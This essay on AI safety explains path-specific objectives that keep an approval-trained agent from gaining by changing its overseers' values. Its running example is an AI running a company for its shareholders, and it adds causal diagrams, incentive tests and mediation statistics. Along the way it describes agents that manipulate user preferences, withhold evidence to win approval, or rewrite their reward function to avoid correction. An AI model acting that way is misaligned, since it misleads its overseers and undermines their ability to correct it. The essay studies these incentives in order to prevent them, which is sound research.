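# Letting an AI agent influence its overseers' beliefs but not their values

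## The proposal and the concepts it uses

Developers train many AI agents on human judgement. A person, called the agent's overseer, rates what the agent did or wrote by giving approval or other feedback, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. This method suits work for which nobody can write down a formula for success, such as summarising a document well or running a business as its owners would wish. The agent may know things that the overseer does not, so an overseer who refuses to learn from it will judge it inaccurately. But while informing the overseer, the agent can also change the overseer in other ways, and some of those changes raise its ratings.

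In *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective*, Ward, Everitt and colleagues trace the difficulty to the fact that people have to observe behaviour before they can evaluate it, so the behaviour can affect them, and an agent can get better feedback by affecting them. A recommender system may increase its users' engagement by making them more emotional, for example, and this incentive exists even when the interaction lasts a single step. Some developers hope to help the overseer with a second AI system that criticises the first. That may make manipulation harder, but the agent's behaviour can still affect its feedback through the overseer's preferences, so the incentive remains.

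One proposal uses a causal model that represents the overseer's beliefs and values as separate variables. The agent may change the beliefs by supplying true information, and it gets credit for any approval that results. To deny it credit for approval that comes from changed values, its designers compute its score as if the overseer's values were those that some default behaviour would have produced, whatever the agent actually did. The agent therefore gains nothing by changing what the overseer values.

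The proposal's scoring method comes from *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022). A path-specific objective is a score that credits an agent only with effects that travel along chosen causal routes. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt designed it to protect "delicate" parts of the world, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to damage by deliberate influence. Their examples include users' preferences and a person's political beliefs, so a designer who followed them closely would shield some beliefs as well as values. The proposal's line between beliefs and values is an addition to their work and needs its own defence.

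The proposal uses a path-specific objective, which removes the agent's reward for changing overseers' values but adds none for preserving them, so those values may still drift as a side effect of whatever else the agent does. *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) contrasts such objectives with impact measures, which penalise an agent when people's preferences depart from what they would otherwise have been, and so give it a reason to stop people from developing new interests.

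### The shareholders and their agent

Suppose that an AI agent runs a manufacturing company and the shareholders score it. The agent plans to fit filters to the factory chimneys, at some cost in profit. It has come upon evidence that the emissions harm people, and it can pass this evidence on or keep quiet. Four variables describe the case:

- A is the agent's decision: silence or report.
- B is the shareholders' belief that the emissions do harm, as a degree of confidence between 0 and 1.
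- W is the weight they give to that harm, in the points of approval they would award for preventing it if they were certain of it.
- R is their approval of the agent's plan, which is the agent's score.

Suppose the filters cost the equivalent of 3 points, so approval is R = B × W − 3. If the agent stays silent, B is 0.2 and W is 5, so approval is −2. If the agent instead sends an accurate report, B rises to 0.8. The report also includes photographs of sick children, which make the shareholders care twice as much about this kind of harm, so W rises to 10 and approval is 5. If the report had changed only their belief, approval would have been 1. Reporting therefore gains the agent seven points, of which three come from the change in belief alone and four need the change in W. The proposal would reward the agent only for the first three.

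The proposal withholds the four points even though it is reasonable to think the photographs did the shareholders good, because it is meant to give the agent no stake in which way its overseers' values change.

### Causal influence diagrams and the test for a control incentive

Researchers use a causal influence diagram to identify precisely which variables an agent can benefit from influencing. The diagram is a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects and never form a cycle. By convention, a square marks the agent's decision, a diamond or octagon marks its score, and circles mark all other variables. If an outside intervention changes a variable, only the variables downstream of it can change as a result. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that recommends a daily calorie intake. The recommendation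 and the user's physical activity both affect the user's fitness, which is the score. The system cannot observe the activity itself, only a step count that the activity produces. A dotted arrow from the step count to the decision shows that the system has this information when it decides.

This kind of graph contains no numbers, so it shows that the recommendation affects fitness but not by how much. A model adds the numbers, as the formula for R does for the shareholders.

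The central notion is the instrumental control incentive, or control incentive for short: the agent can raise its score by influencing a given variable. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define it by a comparison. Take an agent that already acts in the best way for its score, and work out the score it expects. Then work the score out again with one change: the variable X takes the value it would have had under some other decision d, while the agent's actual decision keeps all its other effects. If the two results differ, control over X matters to the score. In symbols, there is a control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy π*,

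$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}_D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathrm{pa}_D]$$

for some decision d. Here U is the score, U with the subscript is the score when X behaves as if the decision had been d, and pa_D is whatever the agent observes before deciding.

The best decision for the shareholders' agent is to report, which scores 5. If B were returned to 0.2, its value had the agent stayed silent, and W stayed at 10, the score would fall to −1. If W were returned to 5 and B stayed at 0.8, the score would fall to 1. Since each change alters the score, the agent has a control incentive on both the belief (B) and the weight (W).

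A first check doesn't require the numbers. Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph with a single decision allows a control incentive on X exactly when it contains a directed path, one that follows the arrows, from the decision to the score through X. The shareholders' graph contains A → B → R and A → W → R, so it allows a control incentive on both B and W. It allows none on the shareholders' upbringing, which affects the score by shaping how much they care about sick children and therefore how they vote, because nothing the agent does today can change their upbringing and so no path leads there from A. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) makes the same point with a lecturer who cannot control whether students fall ill but can control attendance by choosing whether to put the lecture online.

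The test has two limits that matter for the proposal. A path shows that the incentive would exist for some set of numbers, but not necessarily for the actual ones. For example, if the shareholders were certain that the emissions were harmless, whatever anyone told them, B would stay at 0 and the agent would gain nothing by doubling W, even though the graph would still contain the path through W. The graph also cannot show which of two incentives is stronger.

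More seriously, someone has to know where to draw the arrows in the causal diagram. An appendix to *Agent Incentives* presents two diagrams of the same situation. Both are acceptable under an older, weaker notion of causality, but only one gives the right control incentives. Everitt and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that designers already know many causal relationships, because these follow directly from the design of the agent and its objective. But the causal relationships within a shareholder's mind do not.

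The test also can't distinguish honest reports from false ones, because the graph has the same arrow from A to B in either case. The control incentive on B gives the agent a reason to report the evidence, but it would give the agent just as much reason to make a false report that raised B to 0.8. A designer who wants the agent to inform people truthfully has to impose that as a separate requirement.

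### Basic and derived preferences

Before the report, the shareholders would have voted against the filters, because preventing the harm was worth 0.2 × 5 = 1 point to them and the filters cost 3. With B at 0.8, preventing the harm is worth 0.8 × 5 = 4 points, so they vote in favour. Their preference about the filters has reversed, although W is still 5.

A preference like the one about filters is derived from what the shareholders care about and what they believe the facts to be, so it changes when those beliefs change. A basic preference, or value, is one that a person holds for its own sake and that new facts alone need not change. In the example, W measures a basic preference, which is how much the shareholders care that people nearby stay well. The entry on preferences in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who prefers fluoride toothpaste because they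 believe fluoride prevents cavities. If they stop believing this, they may abandon the preference without caring any less about their teeth. In the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's simple model of this kind of change, a person has a fixed ranking of complete ways the world might be. Learning something changes only the probabilities they assign to these, and their preferences among incomplete descriptions of the world shift as a result. The encyclopedia treats a change in the ranking itself as a separate process.

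A rule that an agent must not benefit from changing people's preferences is therefore ambiguous. If the designers read it broadly and blocked every path through the shareholders' preference for filters, the agent would gain no approval from its report, however true and useful, because all of that approval depends on that preference. The proposal makes sense only if the blocked variable is a basic preference and derived preferences can still change with the evidence.

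It also assumes that basic preferences sometimes change and that an agent's behaviour is sometimes the cause. In 1977 the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that stable preferences, combined with changing information about prices and incomes, could account for addiction, habit, fashion and the effects of marketing. If every apparent change of taste were explained this way, W would never change and the proposal would have nothing to prevent. The encyclopedia gives reasons to doubt that the argument covers every case, including the ordinary experience of growing up, bodily changes that alter what people want, and practices such as self-restraint that are hard to describe unless wants can change.

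The source of a change does not determine which kind it is. The photographs in the report are true information, but the doubling of W does not follow from what the shareholders already valued and what they learned from the photographs. They came to care more after seeing them. To classify a change as derived, one has to show that the new preference follows from an older one together with the new belief, not just that a fact caused the change.

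### Two graphs of the same shareholders

In the diagram so far, the agent can gain approval in two separate ways, by influencing what the shareholders believe or by influencing what they care about. A second version of the diagram adds one arrow, from B to W.

```
     Unlinked graph            Linked graph

           B                         B
         ↗   ↘                     ↗ | ↘
       A       R                 A   |   R
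         ↘   ↗                     ↘ ↓ ↗
           W                         W
```

In the unlinked graph, the weight changes only because of something in the report other than its evidence, such as the photographs. Without them, W stays at 5, while B still rises to 0.8. In the linked graph, the change in belief changes the weight. A shareholder who had never thought about factory smoke learns that it makes the neighbours ill, and from then on objects to pollution for its own sake, here and elsewhere. A report without photographs or rhetoric would have the same effect on this shareholder, along the path A → B → W → R.

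The new arrow, from B to W, belongs in the graph only if a change of belief alters the weight itself. Evidence ordinarily affects derived preferences too, but both graphs already include that effect, since approval depends on B and W together. Sometimes the arrow is there only because the designer chose the variables carelessly. If "how much the harm matters" includes an unstated estimate of how many people fall ill, W is partly a belief, and the designer can move that estimate into B and redraw the graph. Redrawing cannot settle whether removing such estimates always leaves a weight that no belief can change, because that is a question about people.

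The proposal's success depends on three questions that are easy to confuse. One is whether anyone can compute the score it calls for. In the unlinked graph, this means letting B respond to the report while keeping W as it would have been if the agent had stayed silent. In the linked graph, B has to count as changed in its direct effect on R but as unchanged in its effect on W. Because of this conflict, B is called a recanting witness in causal theory.

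The division may not exist in people. A designer can write B and W into a model and compute with them even if nothing in a shareholder's mind corresponds to either. Approval alone will not reveal the mistake, because a shareholder with B at 0.8 and W at 5 gives the same score, 1, as one with B at 0.4 and W at 10.

Requiring the agent to say only true things may not protect the shareholders' values. Suppose the agent plans to leave the chimneys alone, so that approval is 3 − B × W. With W held at 5, approval is 2 if the agent stays silent and −1 if it reports honestly. The agent therefore does better by withholding the evidence, even though it tells no lie and gets no credit for changing W. When it does speak, it chooses which true things to say. If the linked graph is the right one, each choice about what the shareholders learn also affects what they will come to value.

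## How an agent's score can leave out one causal path

The calculation is easiest to follow in the unlinked graph, where nothing the shareholders learn changes what they value. Farquhar and colleagues first divide the state of the world into a delicate part and a "robust" part, which the designers are content for the agent to influence. In the proposal, the shareholders' values (W) are delicate and their beliefs (B) are robust.

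### What makes a state delicate

Farquhar and colleagues use "subtlety" for the difficulty of writing a reward for a delicate state, and "manipulability" for the state's openness to deliberate damage. Such a reward can be hard to write for several reasons. There may be no defensible ranking of the possible states, as with people's political views, or there may be one that nobody trusts the designers to write down. The law may forbid the reward, since an agent that deliberately moves an asset's price may be committing market manipulation. Designers may also want to keep roles apart, much as a judge applies the law as it stands and ignores the political consequences.

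Designers may also be unable to enforce a ranking even if they have a good one. An agent that can alter the program computing its reward may delete the penalty for doing so. Overseers' values have a similar weakness. If the agent shows a shareholder a film that wins them over, they are unlikely to mark the agent down for it.

Even if the designers leave W out of the reward formula and reward the agent only for votes, the agent still gains by changing W if votes depend on it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore keep W in the calculation but change which value of W goes into it.

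### Computing the score

The designers first choose a default action, written ā, such as staying silent. For each action a that the agent might take, the score is then

$$\mathbb{E}[R(B(a), W(\bar{a}))]$$

Here B(a) is the belief that follows action a, W(ā) is the value the shareholders would hold after the default action, and R is the approval that results from the two. E is the average over all chance outcomes. Unless a leaves W unchanged, no real shareholder has this combination of belief and value, so the designers have to compute the score from a model.

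The report with photographs gained three points through belief alone. This gain is its path-specific effect, a concept the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined in 2001. An agent that maximises the score also maximises this effect, because the two differ only by a constant.

Adding chance to the example shows what happens to the agent's choices. Let B be 1 if a shareholder believes that the emissions do harm and 0 otherwise, and let W be 1 if the shareholder cares enough about such harm to pay for filters and 0 otherwise. Approval is R = B × W, so a shareholder approves of the filters only if both are 1. The report raises the probability of belief from 0.4 to 0.6. A moving film about a sick child, which contains no evidence about the factory, raises the probability of caring from 0.4 to 0.7. Suppose also that the noise is independent, meaning that whatever else makes a shareholder likely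 to believe the report has no bearing on whether they care. The probability of approval is then the product of the two probabilities.

| Action | P(B = 1) | P(W = 1) | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Film alone | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Report alone | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Report and film | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.24 |

Under the ordinary score, the agent does best by sending both the report and the film, and if it could send only one, it would send the film. Under the path-specific score, the report still scores 0.08 more than sending nothing, but the film adds nothing. If making the film lowers the score at all, the agent will leave it out. Otherwise, sending the report alone ties with sending both.

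This amounts to deleting the arrow from A to W in the graph before computing the score. No path then runs from the decision through W to approval, so there is no control incentive on W according to the graphical test. A still affects W in the real world. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, describes the agent as "imagining that it cannot influence" the delicate variable.

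When the agent acts many times, the designers also have to assume a policy for its later actions and delete every arrow from the agent's actions or the robust state into the delicate state. Experiments alone can supply such a score only for effects within a single step.

### Choosing the baseline

Showing the film adds nothing to the agent's score whatever the default action is, because the score uses the same W(ā) whether or not the agent shows it. The default still matters for other decisions, because by choosing it the designers decide which values the agent will serve. Suppose the agent could propose a cheaper plan that shareholders would approve with probability 0.3 whatever they believed or valued. If the default is silence, the filters score 0.24, so the agent proposes the cheaper plan. If the default is to show the film, W(ā) is 1 with probability 0.7 and the filters score 0.42, so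 the agent proposes the filters.

Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to set it:

| Baseline | What goes in for W | What the designers need |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The values that would develop if a trusted default policy were running | A simulation of the whole system under that policy |
| State | The values that a simple rule predicts from the present state | Knowledge of how values tend to change by themselves |
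| Fixed | The values recorded at the start, or at the time of the decision | A measurement, and grounds to expect little change |

Farquhar and colleagues consider the policy baseline the most principled and the other two approximations to it. For the shareholders, the trusted policy might be the reporting habits of a cautious human manager, and the designers would have to predict how several years of such reports would affect people's concern for the factory's neighbours. With a state baseline, the designers might instead assume that the share who care grows by two percentage points a year. Like the fixed baseline, both start from a measurement of what the shareholders value now, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that psychological states are hard to observe.

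The fixed baseline takes the least work, but it goes out of date. If concern for the neighbours would have grown from 0.4 to 0.6 over ten years anyway, an agent whose baseline stays at 0.4 ends up serving values its overseers no longer hold. The designers can avoid this by measuring again before each decision, but then any change the agent has caused by accident becomes part of the next baseline.

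Whichever method the designers choose, the baseline must not depend on anything the decision affects. Suppose they polled the shareholders after the agent had sent its material and entered the result as W(ā). The film would raise the poll from 0.4 to 0.7 and the score from 0.24 to 0.42, so the agent would again have an incentive to send the film. The baseline also must not depend on the policy being trained, because the standard proofs that training settles on a best policy would then no longer apply.

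### Earlier methods as special cases

Several older safety proposals are path-specific objectives with a particular baseline. One is the frozen preference model in *Agent Incentives*, for a system that recommends posts to a user. The designers train a separate model to predict which posts the user would click, stop updating it, and reward the recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones. This is a fixed baseline, with the user's original opinions as the delicate state. It works only if the model predicts what the user would click with those original opinions, unaffected by posts read since. The paper therefore suggests training the model to predict clicks on each post as if that post were the only one offered.

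A comment on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, gives numbers for such a recommender. The recommender must choose a sequence of five posts, and the user leaves at the first one they don't click. The user clicks a post about cats with probability 0.5 and a first post about pandas with probability 0.4, but anyone who clicks the panda post comes to like pandas and clicks all the rest. Five panda posts bring 2 clicks on average, and five cat posts bring 0.97. If the calculation keeps the user's original opinions, each panda post has a click probability of 0.4, so the panda sequence scores 0.66 and the recommender chooses cats. The commenter warns that learning from one post per user would throw away much of the training data and might make recommendations a lot worse.

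Other proposals treat the agent's reward function as the delicate state. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid, gaining a point for each diamond in the goal area and losing one for each rock. In one scenario, the agent is supposed to learn which of the two its user wants, but discovers that it can get more reward by rewriting its reward function and avoiding correction. One remedy is to judge all future states by the agent's current reward function, which is a fixed baseline. Another, the counterfactual reward, uses the reward function that the user's feedback would have produced if the agent had followed a default policy. This is a policy baseline, and it lets the user's later corrections still count.

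The general idea is older. Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a Quantity While Ignoring Effect Through Some Channel*, credits it to the researcher Chris Olah and gives a formula in which the baseline is the agent's own policy, so the agent has to find a policy that scores best when that same policy is the baseline. In a reader's example, the agent outputs 0 or 1, an opponent copies the output, and the agent scores a point if the two differ, which never happens. If the calculation ignores the agent's influence on the opponent, the agent's best policy is to choose at random, and its computed score is one half. A path-specific score is therefore not a forecast of the approval the agent will actually get.

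Another reader found that Taylor's formula can make an agent ignore useful evidence. Suppose a coin toss settles whether someone will press a button, and the agent sees the coin before choosing to make a paperclip or a staple. The paperclip is worth something only if the button is pressed, and the staple only if it isn't. Because the formula draws the state of the button independently of the coin, the agent always makes whichever product is worth more. Farquhar and colleagues' definition avoids this because it applies the same chance events to both the chosen action and the default. An agent that has already learnt that these shareholders care about children can still take that into account, although it gets no credit for making them care.

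A more recent method, *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, 2025), relies on the same graph test. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has a control incentive on the state and rewards of the current step and all later steps, but a MONA agent has one only on those of the current step. Those rewards include the overseer's approval, so if a film can change the overseer's values before they give that approval, the agent still has an incentive to show the film.

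### The barging example

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate their objective with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point, because the ice cream has mostly melted by the time the agent arrives. The short way earns 10, but a person standing on the path blocks it. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns nothing in itself but opens the short way.

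An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short way, scoring 10 points. The path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate, so its score always assumes the person is on the path, even after barging. The short way is therefore worth 0 to it, and it goes the long way for 1 point. Farquhar and colleagues compare the two agents with a corrected score that deducts 11 points for barging, which gives the ordinary agent −1 and the path-specific agent 1. In a case this simple, the designers could have included that penalty in the reward, but nobody knows how to write the corresponding penalty for changes to a person's values.

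If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the path-specific agent takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by making the agent act at random one time in ten. It sometimes knocked the person in by accident and then took the short path, which brought its average reward to 1.43 and its corrected score to 0.9. They regard this flexibility as mostly desirable, since an agent should respond to the actual state of the world. In the shareholder example, the agent would adapt its plans if a news story, or accidentally one of its own reports, had made the shareholders care more about pollution.

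### Influence without an incentive

Suppose the film also explains clearly how smoke damages the lungs, so that adding it to the report raises the probability of belief from 0.6 to 0.65. The path-specific score for the report and film together is then 0.65 × 0.4 = 0.26, against 0.24 for the report alone. The agent shows the film to gain the extra 0.02, and the probability that a shareholder cares rises to 0.7, just as it would if the agent had been trying to raise it. The score also leaves out any fall in caring. If a film without the explanation put people off and cut the probability of caring to 0.1, real approval would fall to 0.06, but the path-specific score would stay at 0.24 and the agent would have no reason to leave the film out.

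Carey uses a separate term for this, "impact incentive". A variable has an impact incentive if every policy that is best for the score moves the variable more than a set distance from where a baseline policy would have left it, whether or not the agent gains from moving it. A graph allows an impact incentive whenever the variable and the score are both downstream of the decision, even if no path connects the two. The shareholders' values meet this condition even after the designers have removed the path from W to the score.

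Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual Control Incentives*, think the problem is worse than occasional side effects. They imagine a mobile game in which an AI picks each new player's first opponent and profits from what the player then buys. Two swords are equally good, but one is flashier and more expensive. A newcomer who loses to a strong opponent carrying the flashy sword concludes that the sword made the difference, and buys one. Scoring the AI by the newcomer's original ranking of the swords removes its reason to pick that opponent, as long as the choice of opponent changes nothing else the newcomer learns from the match. Armstrong and Gorman argue that if the blocked variable and the score carry information about each other, the agent can learn to behave just as if it were manipulating the blocked variable. The film with the explanation is a small case of this, because the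 material that best informs the shareholders also moves them. In reply, the researchers who defined the control incentive agreed that its absence does not make a variable safe, and said they had added "instrumental" to its name to mark the difference.

The verdict can also depend on what the modeller counts as the agent. Carey's example is a program that learns to estimate the future reward of each available action and then picks the action with the highest estimate. If the whole program is the agent, it has a control incentive on the next state of its surroundings. If the agent is only the part that picks the action, the graph shows no such incentive, even though the program is the same.

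A path-specific objective protects overseers only if their values can withstand unintended influence. Farquhar and colleagues call a state with this property stable. They compare it to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right places, but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or even uses it as a mallet. A single example can show that a state is unstable. In their simulation, for instance, even random recommendations shifted users' tastes. But they know of no way to prove that a state is stable. No manipulable state could be stable under every possible behaviour, because some of those behaviours manipulate it. Frozen preference models and counterfactual rewards also depend on the assumption of stability, which their designers had not acknowledged.

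Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable because they already hold up under pressure from many sides. But they note that this could fail if the content a person finds most interesting, given their present outlook, happens to radicalise them. Carey considers it an open question whether any of the variables researchers have proposed to protect in this way are stable. Overseers' values may be less stable than voters' political preferences, because voters hear from rival parties, while the shareholders may learn almost everything they know about the factory from the agent that runs it. If its reports all happen to shift their values in one direction, there may be no other influence to counter them.

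## What happens to the calculation when beliefs feed preferences

The scores for the report and the film came from the unlinked graph. In the linked graph, an arrow runs from B to W, so a new belief can raise approval both directly and by changing what the shareholders value. The designers still want to credit the agent only for the direct effect.

### The recanting witness

Take a report without photographs, so that it can reach the shareholders' values only by changing what they believe. The designers allow the path A → B → R, but they block A → B → W → R because it passes through those values. To compute the score, they have to enter W as it would have been after silence. Since W depends on B, they must work it out from the belief that a shareholder would have held after silence, and then combine it with the belief that the same shareholder holds after the report:

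$$\mathbb{E}[R(B(\text{report}), W(B(\text{silence})))]$$

Researchers call a quantity like this cross-world, because it combines how one person would respond in two situations that exclude each other.

Statisticians know the problem from mediation analysis, the study of how much of an effect travels through an intermediate variable. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (Steen and Vansteelandt, 2018) uses a trial in which 1,249 unemployed people received invitations to job-search workshops and 552 received a booklet of tips. The workshops may raise people's self-confidence, which can lift their mood directly and can also help them find work, which lifts their mood too. To work out how much of the improvement came through employment, a researcher has to imagine people whose chances of finding work reflect their raised self-confidence, while the direct effect on their mood reflects their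 original level. In the shareholders' case, belief corresponds to self-confidence and value corresponds to employment.

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, worked out when controlled experiments can measure an effect along chosen paths. The answer depends on whether the graph contains a recanting witness, which is a variable that the action has an arrow into and from which at least one chosen path and at least one excluded path continue to the outcome. If the graph shows every common cause of its variables and the chance influences on different variables are independent, the path-specific effect can be calculated from data if and only if there is no recanting witness. In the linked graph, B is a recanting witness because the allowed path and the blocked path both begin with the arrow from A to B. The name fits because a designer who sets B to its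 value after the report for one path has to take that back for the other.

Farquhar and colleagues cite this criterion, but a stray "no" in their sentence reverses it, so that an effect would be unmeasurable only when no such variable exists. Their example shows that they meant the opposite. In their graph of an agent that acts repeatedly, the robust state after the first action affects both later rewards and the later delicate state, and they identify it as the variable that causes the problem. Steen and Vansteelandt state the criterion correctly.

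### What a perfect experiment leaves open

A small example shows how much is missing. As before, B and W are each either 0 or 1, and approval is R = B × W. But now everyone who believes in the harm also cares enough to pay for filters, and nobody else does, so W = B. The designers send the report to a random half of a very large group of shareholders and send nothing to the rest. Of those who receive it, 60 per cent believe in the harm, compared with 40 per cent of those who don't. Average approval is therefore 0.6 with the report and 0.4 without it.

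For the path-specific score of reporting, the designers need the share of shareholders who would believe after the report and would also have believed after silence. Only these shareholders have both B(report) = 1 and W(B(silence)) = 1. The experiment cannot reveal that share, because each shareholder either received the report or did not. Every row of this table fits its results perfectly:

| | Would believe either way | Only after the report | Only after silence | Would never believe | Score of reporting |
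|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report dissuades nobody | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| The two beliefs are unrelated | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Report reverses every belief | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

The score can lie anywhere from 0 to 0.4, and adding more shareholders would not narrow the range. The bottom row is far-fetched, but a report can dissuade some people. For example, a shareholder who had heard alarming rumours might find the agent's evidence weaker than expected and drop the suspicion.

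Farquhar and colleagues point out that designers can make the extra assumptions they need inside a simulated environment. A simulation returns a definite score, but the programmer may have determined that score without noticing. Suppose each simulated shareholder has a random number between 0 and 1 and believes after silence if it is below 0.4. For belief after the report, the programmer could write "believes if the number is below 0.6" or "believes if the number is above 0.4". Both rules make 60 per cent believe, so both programs reproduce the experiment, but reporting scores 0.4 under the first rule and 0 under the second.

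### Why informing earns no credit

Silence scores 0.4, since after silence every shareholder's value matches their belief. Reporting can equal this score but not exceed it. If the report convinces a shareholder of the harm, the calculation counts them as believing in it but not caring about it, because they would not have cared if the agent had stayed silent. Their approval is 1 × 0 = 0, the same as if they had never read the report. A shareholder whom the report dissuades still counts as caring but no longer believes, so the agent loses their approval.

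If the report dissuades nobody, the two actions tie at 0.4, and any penalty for writing the report makes silence score higher. This would be true even if someone discovered the missing share. The designers wanted an agent that informs its overseers, but here the score gives it no reason to, because the score applies the values people would have had without learning what they have learned.

The path-specific score has one benefit, which is that the agent no longer gains by hiding evidence. If the agent plans to leave the chimneys alone, so that approval is 1 − B × W, an honest report cuts real approval from 0.6 to 0.4. An agent scored on real approval would therefore withhold the evidence. Under the path-specific score, silence scores 0.6 and reporting scores at least 0.6.

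Beliefs rarely determine values as completely as W = B implies. Suppose instead that half the shareholders care about pollution whatever they believe, that the other half care only if they believe, and that the report affects belief in the same way in both halves. The agent still scores 0.4 for staying silent. If it reports, it scores 0.6 among those who always care and between 0 and 0.4 among the others, for an overall score of 0.3 to 0.5. Because this range includes 0.4, the designers cannot tell from the experiment whether their score rewards the agent for informing people or punishes it.

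### Why multiplication causes the trouble

The difficulty depends on how approval combines belief and value. If approval were their average, (B + W)/2, reporting would score (0.6 + 0.4)/2 = 0.5. Silence would score 0.4 and real approval after the report would be 0.6, so the agent would get credit for half of the real gain. The designers could compute this score from just the average belief after the report and the average value after silence, which they can measure in the experiment's two groups.

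A product needs one more thing:

$$\mathbb{E}[B(\text{report}) \times W(\text{silence})] = \mathbb{E}[B(\text{report})] \times \mathbb{E}[W(\text{silence})] + \mathrm{Cov}$$

Here W(silence) is short for W(B(silence)). The experiment gives the first term on the right, which is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Cov is the covariance of the two quantities. It is positive if the shareholders who would believe the report tend to be those who would have cared after silence. In the example it can be anywhere from −0.24 to 0.16, and no experiment of this kind shows where in that range it lies.

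Unfortunately, the standard theory of rational choice requires the product, because expected utility multiplies the probability of an outcome by its value. Someone who is certain that the smoke makes people ill, but does not mind, has no reason to pay for filters. Under the additive formula, this person would still give the filters half the maximum score. Designers who adopt that formula to make the calculation possible are therefore scoring the agent by a rule that its overseers do not follow.

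### Assumptions that supply the missing number

One obvious method is to ask the same shareholders before and after the report. If the earlier answers show what each shareholder would have thought if the agent had said nothing, the score is the fraction who said yes both times. This is the fixed baseline again, with each person's value recorded just before the decision. The method is reasonable over an afternoon, provided the first round of questions does not change the answers to the second, but not over several years, because the shareholders would have learned other things and changed on their own. The designers also need questions that can distinguish a person's beliefs from their values when the two do not match as neatly as they do here.

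One could also assume that the two beliefs are independent, which gives 0.24. This is implausible, because a shareholder who already suspects the factory would then be no more likely than anyone else to believe the report. The usual assumption that chance influences on different variables are independent does not imply it either, because B(report) and B(silence) are the same variable in two situations, and the same temperament and background shape both. Steen and Vansteelandt conclude that determining the joint distribution of such a pair requires strong, untestable restrictions beyond the usual ones.

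Even the unlinked graph depends on a cross-world assumption, though a weaker one. Its score of 0.24 for the report requires that whatever makes a shareholder believe the report is unrelated to whether they would have cared after silence. Shpitser (2012), in *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding*, says this kind of assumption rules out hidden common causes between different counterfactual situations, and warns that it is not easy to test. Suppose half the shareholders grew up beside a factory. They believe the report with probability 0.9 and would care after silence with probability 0.7. For the other half, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.1. The averages are still 0.6 and 0.4, but the correct score is now 0.33.

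Designers who know where each shareholder grew up can deal with this by grouping shareholders accordingly, computing the score in each group, and averaging. If they don't know, the common cause creates the same problem as a recanting witness, even though no arrow runs from B to W. Steen and Vansteelandt use the term "recanting district" for a set of variables linked by hidden causes in this way. Grouping works only for characteristics that the agent's action doesn't affect. Designers can't group shareholders by their belief after the report, because that would remove the effect they want to give credit for.

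The designers might prefer to assume that the report never dissuades anyone. This assumption, which statisticians call monotonicity, fixes the score at exactly 0.4. It is plausible for strong evidence from a source that everyone trusts, but much less plausible if some shareholders regard the agent as the company's mouthpiece. Data can refute the assumption but not confirm it. A fall in a group's average belief would show that the report had dissuaded people there, but even if average belief rose in every group, the report might still have dissuaded a minority in each.

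Without such an assumption, the designers know only that reporting scores between 0 and 0.4. If they cautiously score each action at the lowest value the data allow, reporting gets 0 and the agent stays silent. The range shrinks as the evidence gets stronger. A report that convinced 95 per cent of shareholders would have to include at least 35 of the 40 per cent who believe anyway, so its score would lie between 0.35 and 0.4. In the case where half the shareholders always care, such a report would score at least 0.65 against 0.4 for silence, so even cautious designers would reward it. Bounds are therefore least useful when the evidence is mixed, which is when overseers most need an honest guide.

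### Random draws and recanting twins

Some statisticians replace the cross-world quantity with one that experiments can measure. The designers enter the value of a shareholder drawn at random from the group that received no report, instead of the value this shareholder would have held after silence. Reporting then scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The designers must score silence the same way, which gives 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The agent therefore scores 0.08 more by reporting than by staying silent, the same difference as in the unlinked graph.

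Gong and Zhu (2021), in *Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality*, reach a similar quantity differently, by computing the credited path with an independent copy of all the chance influences. They count it as an advantage that a recanting witness is no longer an obstacle, but using an independent copy changes what the quantity means. Wu, Bai and Cui (2026), in *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses*, object that independent draws remove the connection between two responses of the same individual, so the result no longer reflects the characteristics behind both.

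When values are drawn at random, the score an agent uses to choose what to say no longer depends on which shareholders learn what. One report might convince the shareholders who would care about the harm anyway, and another might convince an equal number who would not. Both reports get the same score, although only the first would win approval from people whose values had stayed as they were. Drawing each value from shareholders with a similar background would reduce the error but not remove it.

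Farquhar and colleagues point out that even an inaccurate estimate removes the control incentive on the delicate state, as long as what the designers enter for that state does not depend on the agent's action. This is a reason to accept such approximations. A designer who uses random draws may misjudge how much a report is worth, but the agent still cannot raise its score by changing W.

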